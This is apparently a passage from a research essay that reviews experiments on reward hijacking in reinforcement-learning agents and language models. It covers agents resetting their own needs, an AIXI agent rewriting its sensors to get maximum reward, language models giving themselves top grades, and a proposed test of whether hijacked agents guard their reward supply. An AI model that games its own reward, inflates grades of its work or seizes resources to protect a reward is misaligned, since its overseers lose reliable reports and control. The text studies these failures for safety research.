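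The shortest route to the goal typically takes 17 steps. An agent that resets its needs and then walks to the goal receives a reward of 0.75 for the reset and about 0.97 for the goal. Its needs grow back slightly on the way, which reduces its reward by a few hundredths, so its total is about 1.7 before discounting. An agent that never reaches the goal receives at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and always found a route to the goal with a total reward of at least 1.46 after discounting.

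Satiation therefore doesn't explain why the agents failed. They could get little more reward from satisfying their needs, but the reward for reaching the goal was as large as ever. A perfect reward maximiser would have reset its needs once or twice and then solved the task.

The agents also didn't sit still. They chose among their seven actions almost at random and usually wandered until time ran out. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. Unlike Olds's rats, which pressed their lever obsessively, the agents didn't overuse the reset. An agent choosing at random would use it on about 14% of steps, and the typical agent used it on between 6% and 27%, depending on the version of the experiment.

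Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random resets its needs about every seven steps, which keeps them low and earns it nearly all the available relief. It gets this reward as soon as it presses but seldom reaches the goal, so the algorithm may mostly learn when to press. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually very early in training, but it rarely learned to reach it again.

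A small penalty for each reset solved the problem. Metoyer tested this in the version of the door task where 1 run in 20 had succeeded. A penalty of 0.01 per press raised this to 3 in 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20 in 20 and cut the typical attempt from 635 steps to 35. Even without a penalty, a reset is worth very little to an agent that solves the task, because the agent relieves some of its needs on the way to the goal. In a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that a perfect maximiser would stop using the reset once the penalty exceeded about 0.011. Effort always carries some penalty for animals, so an aversion to effort might help keep them on task where these agents drifted.

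Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses before training the agents, and 9 of them failed. At a cost of 0.1, Metoyer had expected 17 of 20 agents to keep resetting their needs and 3 to solve the task. Metoyer had also expected needs that grow back to make agents hurry, but these agents learned the task no faster than agents whose needs didn't grow back.

Another prediction failed for agents without the reset, which could still game their needs by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. When needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 agents did this in the door task. Metoyer expected the same in the second task, but by the end of training only 1 agent in 80 was still picking up the key more than five times per attempt, and it solved the task anyway. The habit didn't benefit the agents, because it relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. The arguments for both idleness and seizure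 usually start from what would maximise reward, but Metoyer's agents often did something else.

### Nothing to seize

Metoyer's grid contained nothing worth seizing. The agent's needs returned to 0.5 at the start of each attempt, whatever it had done before, and no amount of resources would have raised the ceiling of 0.75. The agent had no way to protect this reset, and even one that planned years ahead would have had no reason to, because the reset couldn't break and nobody could take it away.

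The main comparison also can't show whether satiation makes a hijacked agent passive, because it compares agents that could hijack their reward with agents that couldn't, and both groups had needs that could be satisfied. To test the effect of satiation, Metoyer would have had to compare two groups that could both hijack their reward, only one of which could be satiated.

One of Metoyer's smaller experiments comes closer. Some agents got a fixed bonus every time they picked something up or opened a door, with no limit on the total. All 20 learned to repeat these actions, picking up the key about 297 times per attempt. None of the 40 agents trained the same way, but with needs instead of the bonus, did this. A ceiling on reward can therefore stop an agent from endlessly pursuing an easy reward. But these agents were exploiting the reward through ordinary actions, and they had no supply to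 protect either.

### Agents that never have enough

An agent can go idle even if it has no needs that can be satisfied. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small working versions of AIXI, a theoretical reward maximiser. In one demonstration, the agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile let it alter its own sensors so that every later reward would be the largest whole number the program could safely handle, about $10^{16}$. The agent planned six steps ahead, and as soon as the second tile came within that range, it went straight there. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful again.

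This agent had no hunger, fatigue or tolerance. Its horizon was short, but a longer one would have given it no reason to act differently, because nothing in the maze could undo the change. The demonstration shows that a safe supply of reward is enough to make a reward maximiser look idle. Aslanides built it to illustrate a point, so it doesn't measure how often agents behave this way.

An earlier attempt to model addiction, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), added a "drug" fruit to the video game Snake. An ordinary seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. The drug gave 30 and added four squares in one version, and gave 120 and added eight in another. A longer snake is more likely to crash, so the drug gave a larger immediate reward but a smaller reward for each square of growth.

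Agents that played the game with an active drug scored lower than agents that played a version where the drug had no effect. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant, so they may have been eating whatever was nearest. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that would guarantee addiction and chose the stronger drug to meet it. By their own numbers, however, the drug's reward would have to be more than 55 times as large as a seed's, and it was only six times as large.

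The drug was a tempting reward within the rules of the game, so eating it wasn't really hijacking. The snake never got full. It also had no supply to guard, because the game always kept one drug on the board. It could protect its future reward only by staying alive, which would have meant eating fewer drugs.

The language models that graded their own work did hijack their reward, and no amount of it could satisfy them, because a top grade gave the same reward in the last round as in the first. Africa and Ting found a large gap between the models' grades and the true quality of the work when the task was writing summaries, but a gap of only about 0.20 when the task was judging whether film reviews were positive. They suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when it is hard to know what grade good work would get.

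The training method subtracted a running average from each reward. This rescaling resembles tolerance, but the models kept giving themselves high marks.

The models could not protect this reward, because they could only write an answer and a grade, and they had no reason to, because nobody threatened to take the grading away. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they had no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it. That model would be acting on the world outside the task, which none of their models could do.

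### Can machines tell when they have had enough?

Giving a machine bounded goals, which it can complete, might make it safer, but only if the machine responds to the bounds. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that such goals reduce the incentive for extreme actions.

Pihlakas tested agents in a small grid with food. When more food was always better, the best trained agents, the language model GPT-4o-mini and a simple program of hand-written rules all scored about 20. When agents lost points for eating too much as well as too little, the hand-written rules scored 8, but neither the trained agents nor GPT-4o-mini learned to keep their intake within bounds. The trained agents scored between −91 and −92, and GPT-4o-mini scored −93 in a single run, about the same as an agent that moved at random (−91).

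*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and told two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, their current levels and rewards in text. The models chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps. Both mostly kept a single need near its target, but when they had two needs, they often managed well for a while and then overfed one of them.

In one run, GPT-4o mini balanced both needs for about 40 steps, then raised the second to 227 units above its target, even though it lost points for going more than 10 above. In another run, it consumed more and more and finished almost 11,000 units above the target. Near the end, it gained 325 points per step for consuming and lost more than 100,000 for the excess.

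These 2024 models are far weaker than current ones, which may do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also describe examples of failures without reporting how often each occurred. They suspect that the models were partly copying their own earlier actions. If so, the models would be a poor example of either view, since they were giving up reward.

The models couldn't hijack anything, because they could change a need only by consuming, and nobody threatened their supply. In one of Pihlakas's grids, two agents shared a single food tile where only one could eat at a time, so either could have guarded the food by staying put. But agents earned points for letting the other eat, and guarding would have lost them those points. GPT-4o-mini scored 11 and the hand-written rules 42, while the trained agents did about as badly as random movement. We can't tell from those scores whether they hogged the food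 or failed to eat.

### A direct test

To test the disanalogy argument directly, researchers would need to give an agent a hijacked reward that it can lose. They could replace Metoyer's reset with a lever that pays 1 per step, and add a robot that has a 1% chance at each step of carrying the lever away for good. The agent could shut a gate to keep the robot out, which would cut the risk to 0.1% per step but take ten steps without reward. These numbers match the earlier example of protecting a supply.

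The researchers would then train agents that differ in only one limit. The table gives the expected returns, with a discount factor of 0.99 except in the last row.

| Agent | Keep pressing | Shut the gate first |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 50 | 74 |
| Must rest after every step | 25 | 31 |
| Permanently sated after 20 units | 17 | 15 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.002 |

The agent that gets tired takes twice as long both to press and to shut the gate, but it still gains from shutting the gate. The agent whose need can be satisfied does better to press at once, because it will probably collect most of its 20 units before the robot comes. The short-sighted agent gains almost nothing from shutting the gate. Full habituation, as Dubey and colleagues modelled it, should have much the same effect as short-sightedness, since it halves the discount factor.

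If agents without limits shut the gate and sated or short-sighted ones didn't, satiation and short horizons would be enough to make a hijacked agent passive. This would support the second premise of the disanalogy argument, that biological limits would keep animals passive anyway. If the agents without limits also ignored the gate, that would support the idle view, provided they could learn that the gate helps.

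Metoyer's results show why that last condition matters. The researchers should first check that each agent can learn to protect an ordinary reward, such as a food dispenser, in the same grid. They should also include a gate that doesn't stop the robot, because an agent that shuts this gate as often as the working one isn't doing it to protect its reward.

Every agent should also spend time in a grid without a gate. Even an agent with no limits has nothing better to do there than press the lever, so it should look as passive as the others. This would reproduce the problem with a rat in a bare cage.

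The threat in the final test should be new to the agent. If the robot steals the lever thousands of times during training, the agent may shut the gate only out of a habit that training rewarded. The seizure view predicts that a capable agent will recognise a danger it has never encountered. Researchers could train agents against several other threats, such as a flood or a failing battery, and introduce the robot only at the end.

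Shutting a gate is also a modest precaution compared with taking resources that others need. Pihlakas plans an environment that would record whether an agent takes a better reward at another agent's expense. Researchers could also use the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where language models hold stores of energy and can share them or attack one another. Researchers could give some of these agents a lever that runs on energy and see whether they take only what they need to keep it running or continue to take energy from the others.
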